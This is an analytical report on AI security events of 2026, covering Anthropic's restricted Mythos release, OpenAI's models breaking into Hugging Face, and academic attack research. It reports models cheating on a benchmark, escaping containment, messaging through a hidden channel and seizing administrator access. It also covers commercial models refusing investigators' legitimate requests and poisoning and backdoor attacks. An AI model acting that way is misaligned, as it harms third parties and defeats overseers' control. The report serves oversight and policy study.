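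Some commentators had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Epoch AI traced this partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Newer and harder tests showed a clear gap.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear, because no benchmark was hard enough to distinguish between the best models. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations had publicly recorded. The total was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. This rise coincided with Mythos Preview, but also with a surge in spending on the search for flaws, including Anthropic's $100 million in credits. With the same money, defenders might have found many of the same flaws using older models.

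The security start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of unfamiliar code, so this is weak evidence that the small models could have done the original work. A test on curl, a widely used code library, is better evidence. Its maintainers had reportedly scanned it with several AI tools before Project Glasswing, and Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily audited code in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

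Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. This matters because human checking had become the slowest part of the work. The clearest advance was in exploitation, the skill attackers need most, which supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. And if older models could already find many of the flaws, the organisations left out of Glasswing were at less of a disadvantage than they feared.

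### Unauthorised use from the first day

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. They had reached it through the computing environment of one of Anthropic's contractors. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that a person working for a contractor appears to have helped, which would make that person an insider.

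The group showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's source said the members had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity (SiliconANGLE, 2026), a claim that nobody outside Anthropic could check.

Anthropic responded that it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems. The wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the access from journalists two weeks after it began, although the company did not say so. Jungco reported in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the contractor's identity and the full extent of the access remained unclear. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so other developers can't learn from it which control failed, how Anthropic ended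 the access or whether it warned its partners.

The group used the model on computers that others controlled, and there is no sign that anyone copied the weights. That made the incident less serious than a theft of the weights, because Anthropic or the contractor could still shut off access. But RAND's measures for guarding weights might not have prevented the incident. A company that gives others access to a model also depends on the controls of every contractor and customer who can use it.

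In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, security chief of Contrast Security, said such a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also inferred that China must already have breached the model, but offered no evidence. His point about the number of people with access is more convincing, and it became stronger after June, when Glasswing had roughly four times as many members.

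*Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a commentary from the security research firm IANS, advises companies to examine their AI vendors more closely.

### Who could defend themselves first

Anthropic's choices determined which governments could test their own systems. Before the announcement, the company briefed the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Commerce Department, and it gave the model to the National Security Agency, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). But the forum group had the model before CISA did, according to Tech Brew (2026). In June, a US official said an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official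 says* (2026).

Outside the United States, the UK AI Security Institute tested the model and described its work in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The European Union waited much longer for access. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in April that he was keen to share the technology with allied governments, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*.

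Anthropic agreed around the end of May to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). A US export order then blocked the agency's access in June. ENISA received a successor model, Mythos 5, only in September (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). By then, OpenAI had given ENISA a comparable model.

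The Linux Foundation was a launch partner in Glasswing, other open-source maintainers could apply for access, and Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source bodies. Most maintainers, though, encountered Glasswing through the bug reports they received. No university was a named launch partner. Anthropic supported two academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which let researchers measure the model's abilities, but this is a much smaller role than choosing what to scan or seeing the results first.

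### The arguments over restricted release

Anthropic mainly argued that it had no safeguards strong enough to stop criminals from misusing the model, and that defenders needed time before rivals released something similar. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Starting with makers of widely used software could also protect people who had no access to the model. Anyone who updates Firefox, including a European bank outside the programme, benefits from Mozilla's 271 repairs.

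That benefit does not extend to software that only the bank uses. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, argues that the restriction left European banks, software companies and governments unable to test their defences against the model and more dependent on American suppliers. Anthropic had good reasons to start with a small group, but those reasons do not explain why a private American firm should decide which central banks get access first.

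A short head start also has limited value if the people repairing the software can't keep up. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public nine weeks after launching Glasswing, before the first 90-day disclosure period could have ended. The restriction therefore gave the most time to organisations with large security teams, which could act on the findings at once.

Restricted release still seems better justified than immediate general release, given the jump in exploitation that Epoch AI measured. Anthropic was weaker at selecting members and supervising contractors, and it could have improved both without opening the model to everyone.

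### What Claude Fable 5 changed

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to existing users of Mythos Preview. Anthropic said at the launch that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers any request they flag as about hacking and most requests about biology or chemistry. Anthropic also began keeping all customers' traffic with these models for 30 days so it could investigate attacks.

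Anthropic had at first restricted who could use the model. It then gave the public the model's general abilities but kept the strongest hacking abilities for the Glasswing partners, whom Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A hospital security team outside that group might still get only the older model's help with its most important tasks.

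The timing is reason for some scepticism. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it said its own safeguards were strong enough. It reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests, although the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

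Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either new model. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to ensure it complied. Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had told the government that its researchers might have found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to a news report on Rep. Liccardo's website. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent and fair process set out in law.

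Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview after the order, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders on 26 June. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Fortune, 2026).

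European politicians drew a lesson about dependence on foreign suppliers. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it (Fortune, 2026). In April, Anthropic had chosen who could use its models, but by June its foreign partners also needed the US government's consent.

### Staged access at other developers

OpenAI introduced its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Mythos Preview. It may have been imitating Anthropic or following a plan already under way. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but only after the US government asked it to, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

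It is harder to establish whether staged access had become a norm. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, some commentators cited the lack of any disaster as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. If the field already considered restricted release obligatory, one would expect them to have blamed OpenAI for skipping it, but they did not.

By autumn, Anthropic at least had made the practice more formal. On 6 October it opened an expanded verification programme with three levels of access and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. Security professionals could now apply instead of waiting for Anthropic to choose them, although Anthropic still decided who qualified.

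## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: who detects, discloses and investigates

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform where many academics and companies share open models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. They were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, the academic benchmark of hacking ability. The models themselves were the intruders, unlike in the case of Mythos Preview, where Anthropic had to keep the wrong people from using a model. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did.

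### From the break-in to the disclosure

Two models took part. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers. The other, which did most of the damage, was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards to measure the full extent of their hacking skills. OpenAI reconstructed most of the dates below in a technical report in August.

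| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **7** | OpenAI restarts its hacking evaluations after repairing an earlier breach |
| **8** | Models under evaluation reach the public internet |
| **11 to 13** | They break into part of Hugging Face's production systems |
| **16** | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent |
| **17** | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data was affected |
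| **19** | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own research systems |
| **20** | OpenAI finds evidence that its models were involved, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| **21** | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |
| **25** | OpenAI stops all training and use of the prototype |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It also advised users to replace their own access tokens as a precaution, which left university laboratories and companies dealing with the effects of a test they had not known about.

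Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says it went to local police, while The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* names the FBI. Both may be right, since Hugging Face referred to "agencies". The report made sense because police can get a court order to identify an unknown attacker, which a private company can't do alone. OpenAI ended up making the connection itself. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face about evidence from its own investigation, some of which Hugging Face recognised.

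In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The August report suggests that this claim gave OpenAI too much credit. The alert that started OpenAI's response came three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and it concerned activity against OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the break-in. By then, Hugging Face had contained the attack without OpenAI's help.

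### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for about two months. In May, models in training began exchanging messages through an unintended channel, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both around that time.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research systems. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the models were using the message channel to move through the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) brought this decision to wider attention.

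A more serious warning followed a week later. The models' activity overloaded an internal service, and on 5 July responders found that the models had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the flaw it knew about and reported it to the software's maker, JFrog, the next day. On 7 July it restarted the evaluations, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood why the messages between models mattered. Within a day, models were on the internet again.

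Google failed to search its logs in the Ding case, whereas OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of 27 June but let the run continue. The danger came from one of the company's own tests. Security teams usually look for an outsider or a dishonest employee, so tracing the strange activity to that test may have reassured the staff.

OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default. With hindsight, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But the June decision shows that an alert is not enough if the person who receives it lets the run continue.

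The employee also said that related incidents had been happening inside OpenAI for a while. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor for OpenAI, told Booth that environments of this kind are "notoriously insecure". She had audited systems used in nuclear plants, where operators often cut the physical connection to the internet. OpenAI had described its environment as highly isolated, but it was not physically disconnected from the internet.

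### Why the investigators used a Chinese open-weight model

Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, far too many for people to read quickly. Its investigators first tried to analyze the record with leading commercial models. This meant submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

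The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. They ran it on their own computers, so the stolen credentials and the details of the attack stayed inside the company. They finished in hours what they thought would normally take days.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had an interest in telling this story. But it wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before they need it. A large company can do this, but a small university department may not have the hardware.

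OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its programme of trusted access for defenders, which will help Hugging Face in any future attack. Defenders who have not enrolled will face the same obstacle, and would have to apply for verification while dealing with an attack. The staged access that Anthropic and OpenAI offer therefore needs to reach ordinary defenders in advance, including those whose software is not important enough for them to be invited early.

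The episode also complicates the debate over open-weight models. A rule that barred American companies from using Chinese models would have denied Hugging Face the one it used. But when Hugging Face wrote its disclosure, it could not rule out that the attacker was using an open-weight model too.

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to study the models' behaviour: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the report, they took no payment from OpenAI, but the company gave them free use of its model for the analysis, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

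The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The extra days mattered because the first set of records, about 285 transcripts of the models' work, had serious gaps. By the end they had around 1,300 transcripts, and their checks suggested that these covered the great majority of the relevant activity. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

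The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July and concentrated on the last week. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators stated that, apart from the redactions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked redaction concerned how the company had trained and used the prototype. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the investigators made changes that included revising its emphasis and tone.

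OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, all about the models and the test. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. They also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The period under review began after the warnings in May and ended before the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The decision of 27 June fell within that period, but none of the questions covered it. The public has to rely on OpenAI's account of how its own staff acted.

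The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not question the prototype. They had too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, read much of it. Sol made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They disclosed all this, which makes their report easier to trust, but the problem remains unsolved for the next inquiry of this size.

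Wijk and colleagues thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. Few companies would show outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while still dealing with an incident. The exercise is weaker as a model for accountability, because the company under investigation chose to invite the investigators and the questions needed its agreement.

### Disclosure without a legal duty

No US law required OpenAI to disclose its role. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* notes that no federal rules require reporting on internal models or incidents, and the reporting laws in California and New York apply only to far greater harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for better rules on sharing information.

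OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing its role one day after finding the evidence. But staying silent would have been risky, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, told the police and begun to collect evidence that pointed towards OpenAI. Companies have less reason to disclose an incident when nobody outside is hurt. As CNAS (2026) reports, Greenblatt argues that incidents confined to a company's own systems can stay hidden, so the public may see only "the tip of the iceberg".

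Even so, companies have disclosed some incidents of that kind. The day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another internal model that had escaped its test environment. Anthropic had described unauthorised access by an internal version of Mythos in April. The reading list in CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures* includes Anthropic's account of three real-world incidents in its hacking evaluations and UK AISI's account of one of its tests. Organisations may be making a habit of publishing such accounts, but each still decides what to include.

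### Washington's response

The White House was preparing a framework for overseeing the most powerful models when the incident happened. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials presented it to selected companies in early August but did not let them photograph it. The final version had no process for reporting incidents to the public, and the White House planned to keep the framework confidential.

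Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI in early September. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Hawley called the company's conduct "reckless" and accused it of omitting important details from its August report. He also complained that METR and Redwood had seen too little of the events before and after the attack. He asked for internal communications, technical information and the reasoning behind the leadership's decisions by 1 October. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

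Hawley's requests concerned the matters that the outside inquiry had excluded. Congress, unlike METR and Redwood, can subpoena a company's records, but Hawley's letter was only a request, even though it set a deadline.

In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Mehta (2026) finds deep flaws in the security practices of frontier developers and in how the government oversees them. According to a summary of the same title by UDLAP, a Mexican university, the commentary calls for enforceable containment standards, mandatory reports when a test breaches its limits, and stronger evaluation requirements.

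CSIS held a public event on the subject on 24 August with the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US law and policy at the institute, said that companies' voluntary reports had proved insufficient. According to LawAI, Arnold wanted mandatory reporting combined with the power to investigate serious incidents, more insight into how companies use models internally, and a government able to respond. The power to investigate seems the most important. A reporting rule alone would have produced a document much like the one OpenAI published anyway, whereas an investigator could have asked the staff on call why they let the run continue.

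The main objection to compulsion is that it may make companies less candid. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter warns that rules that discourage voluntary reports could leave both government and industry knowing less. This is a real danger if companies expect every admission to be used as evidence against them. A law could reduce it by protecting prompt, honest reports and penalising concealment. The CSIS panel discussed such legal protections.

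Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other companies responded to the incident with a voluntary safety alliance. In *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, the consumer group Public Citizen dismissed the idea that such an initiative could replace regulation. At the end of November, companies still decided what, when and how to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

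### Who is liable when an AI agent breaks in

A person who did what OpenAI's models did would almost certainly face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made this point at a Senate hearing about the attack. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would make them read like an indictment that included a confession.

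Proving intent would be difficult. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. No one at OpenAI asked the models to attack anyone, and the company did not link them to the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under current law.

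Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, disagrees. Kajunju argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident can claim it did not know its models could behave this way. After the second or third incident, a company knows what may happen when it runs the same kind of test.

OpenAI's August report gives this argument some support, because its staff had seen models reach the internet without permission in May. But knowing that a model might break into some computer looks more like recklessness or negligence than an intention for it to break into a particular one. Kajunju's argument would therefore probably be more useful in a civil lawsuit, where a victim could argue that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

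Other experts told Johnson that the Federal Trade Commission could treat unauthorised hacking by a company's agents as an unfair or deceptive practice. The commission would not need to find a guilty individual, but it would have to stretch a consumer protection law to cover an internal test. New legislation is another possibility, though Bailey doubted that amending the hacking law would help, since such laws are supposed to apply regardless of the technology.

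The uncertainty matters for security as well as for justice. In the earlier example of the stolen model, a company stopped short of SL5 because most of the loss would fall on others. Containment has the same problem, because stronger isolation costs OpenAI money and delays its research, while Hugging Face and its users suffer much of the harm if isolation fails. Clear liability would make the company that runs the test pay for some of that harm.

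### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then let individual projects resume as each met stricter conditions. On 18 August, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had since paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

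The attack was one reason for the pause. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

The company now isolates risky work behind several independent barriers, so that a single failure should not allow access to the internet. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as Sol. Automated systems examine a model's actions and written reasoning, and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't.

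This means the staff on call now need a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. A known weakness of the method is that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what it is doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions research by Anthropic and others that found this. OpenAI told Fortune it had designed its training to reduce the risk that models learn to hide their intentions.

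OpenAI also planned to specify who may pause work, isolate systems and notify outsiders when a model misbehaves. The same month, it dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Spreading the work could embed safety throughout the company or leave nobody clearly in charge of it.

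In September a research model gained limited access to the internet despite the new barriers, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In June, by contrast, it had let an evaluation continue after an alert about its models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the September incident, the pause and further measures: frontier training no longer has any live connection to the internet, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

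OpenAI also introduced safety cases, structured and evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. These reviews cover internal use, which no US law governed at the time of the attack. How much they protect outsiders depends on whether someone independent of the project can reject a safety case.

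Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic maintained its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Anthropic has also reported incidents in its own evaluations, which makes that claim harder to accept fully. Pausing after a containment failure was thus OpenAI's practice in 2026, but frontier developers did not yet expect it of one another.

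### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the autumn. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described claims that some material had gone to an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed the dismissals and called the matter a "breach of trust".

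OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but did not specify what information was involved. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust.

The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

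Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. In OpenAI's account, the researchers resemble insiders who misuse legitimate access, while the researchers say they used that access for its intended purpose. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling such conversations because they could give away valuable techniques.

But outside evaluators need to talk to staff as well as read documents. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled its records, and were grateful that many were forthcoming. Evaluators will struggle to understand a company's data if its staff are afraid to discuss it. The three researchers wrote that they feared the dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

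A company that invites evaluators could reduce the risk to both sides by agreeing in writing which staff may speak to them, what those staff may discuss, and whom to ask when in doubt. OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood at the outset on what the two organizations could publish. Staff who deal with evaluators need equally clear terms, especially if OpenAI keeps its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company, as the three researchers urged it to.

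## Academic attack research and what companies do with it

Academics influence AI security by finding and publishing flaws in AI systems, building tests that companies adopt, and teaching the people companies hire. One of these tests is ExploitGym, the benchmark on which OpenAI's models were trying to cheat when they broke into Hugging Face. Academics have no authority over companies, so they can't order a repair or demand to see logs. Studies of practitioners in 2023 and 2024 found that little of the research on attacks had reached everyday work.

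### Six attacks and the access they need

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) checked whether real systems give attackers the access needed for each of the six attacks that academics study most. Between April and July 2023, they anonymously surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in companies, asking what outsiders could see, submit or change.

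| Attack | What the attacker does | Systems that gave outsiders the necessary access |
|---|---|---|
| **Poisoning** | Corrupts training data to make the model worse | 6.6% |
| **Backdoor** | Corrupts training data so that a chosen signal later triggers a chosen answer | 4.7% |
| **Evasion** | Alters an input so that the finished model misjudges it | 34.6%, or 4.1% if the attacker also needs the model itself |
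| **Model stealing** | Queries a model and trains an imitation on its answers | 35.3% |
| **Membership inference** | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | 37.3% |
| **Attribute inference** | Works out properties of the training data from the model's weights | 4.8% |

Each attack was possible against some real systems, but academics often assumed an unusual amount of access. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the researchers altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data. Fewer than 11 per cent of practitioners took that share of their data from public sources, where a stranger might tamper with it. About half took less than 10 per cent or none. In 25 of 40 papers on model stealing, the attacker needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only about 12 per cent of practitioners set a limit in that range. More often they allowed no queries, fewer than 100,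 or an unlimited number.

These comparisons make the gap look wider than it is. A company that allows unlimited queries is also exposed to an attack that needs 1,000, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that almost 29 per cent of the systems allowed at least 100. Generous assumptions about attackers are also useful because a defence that withstands an attacker with full access should withstand one with less. They mislead when a company treats a paper's attack success rate as an estimate of its own risk.

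The survey describes the AI of mid-2023, before agents were common. Over half the practitioners worked with small inputs of up to about 1,000 measured properties, and the researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who only used tools such as ChatGPT. Respondents could also report only the access they knew about, and an insider such as Linwei Ding has far more access than that.

Practitioners who knew more about AI security did not report giving outsiders noticeably less access. If the research had shaped companies' decisions, one would expect some difference.

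### Why practitioners gave the attacks low priority

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) examined what keeps companies from defending their machine-learning models against attacks. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, whom they recruited mostly through the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security. Nearly half did not know about such attacks, and only one had put a defence in place.

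Hardly anyone had asked the participants to protect their models. Clients and managers wanted working models on time, and compulsory security training covered passwords and phishing. One participant considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Security teams worked apart from the people who built models, and several participants assumed that protecting a model was someone else's job.

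Those who took the threat seriously still had to pay for a defence. A contractor who worked on military data thought a defence would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate, and one participant said a bank would not accept lower accuracy because the bank would lose money.

Only three participants had studied such attacks in a university course. All three could name a threat, but none could describe a defence concretely. Other participants found research papers hard to follow and even harder to turn into working software. Several wanted defences built into the programming libraries they already used, which would also reach people who never read the research.

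Interviews with 21 people can't show how common each obstacle is, and these participants worked on products such as sales forecasts, not frontier models. They may sometimes have been right to give defenses low priority. A quarter of the systems that Grosse and colleagues surveyed gave outsiders no access, and a company has little reason to pay for protection against queries that outsiders can't send. But almost none of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had tested their models for these weaknesses, so most couldn't judge their risk.

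### What 21 AI agent products use

A manipulated agent can do more damage than a manipulated classifier, because it can run commands and change files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares academic work on agent security with the features of 21 agent products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, as of April 2026.

| Mechanism | How it limits an agent | Academic papers | Products that use it |
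|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope configuration** | The user sets which folders, networks or services the agent may reach | 4 | 16 |
| **Runtime approval** | The agent asks the user before it takes a sensitive action | 5 | 15 |
| **Policy specification** | The user writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| **Trust labelling** | The user marks which sources of data the agent may trust | 8 | 0 |
| **Intent anchoring** | An automatic check compares each action with the user's original request | 5 | 0 |

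Wang and colleagues conclude that academics have put too much effort into automatic defences that no company uses. They treat the 21 products as a natural experiment in which separate teams all found they needed human control, and want academics to take the result seriously.

Their own counts only partly support the complaint. The three mechanisms in wide use account for 22 of the 35 papers in the table. Policy specification attracted more papers than any other mechanism, and 14 products use it, but academics and companies differ in how they expect rules to be written. Academics tend to design formal rule languages that few users can write, whereas products such as Claude Code accept rules in ordinary language and rely on the agent to interpret and follow them.

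Widespread use of a measure does not show that it works. A company may choose approval prompts because they are cheap to build, because its rivals have them, or because they leave the user responsible when something goes wrong. Wang and colleagues report that the popular measures can perform badly. One coding task may produce dozens of approval requests, and users tire of reading them. Each click on "always allow" expands an agent's permissions, and only two products offered a way to reduce them again. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database after someone had given it overly broad permissions.

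A count of zero is also weak evidence. One academic system, RTBAS, asks for approval only when an action looks risky. It stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments and made the agent only 2 per cent less useful, but no product had adopted it. The counts also come from public documentation, so they miss any checks that companies don't disclose.

Better arguments for keeping people involved don't depend on what companies sell. A user's request often leaves out information needed to judge whether an action is acceptable, and a checking model can't supply it. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that checks it. These are good reasons to study how people supervise agents, as Wang and colleagues propose. They want academics to improve on current products rather than copy them, much as researchers once redesigned browser warnings that most people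 ignored.

Operators of critical infrastructure would gain even less from copying software companies. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) note in *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* that researchers often test defences offline, on models they can inspect. A power company may have to protect a supplier's closed model that runs alongside old equipment, and it can't shut down the grid to test a defence.

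### Why coordinated disclosure fits AI poorly

Coordinated disclosure lets academics publish a flaw without giving attackers a head start. In ordinary software, they report the flaw privately to the maintainer, who confirms it, judges its severity and writes a fix, ideally before an agreed deadline, often 90 days. The flaw also gets an entry in CVE, a public catalogue started in 1999, so that users know to update the program.

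The procedure works best when a flaw has a clear owner, a straightforward fix and a severity that people can agree on. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI flaws often lack these features.

Responsibility for a flaw is unclear because companies build on one another's models. The flaw may lie in training data from the internet, in weights that one company published and another adapted, or in the surrounding code. Almost half the practitioners in the survey by Grosse and colleagues had adapted a model that someone else trained. A researcher who finds a flaw in a medical assistant based on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, might have to tell Meta or the firm that sells the assistant, or both.

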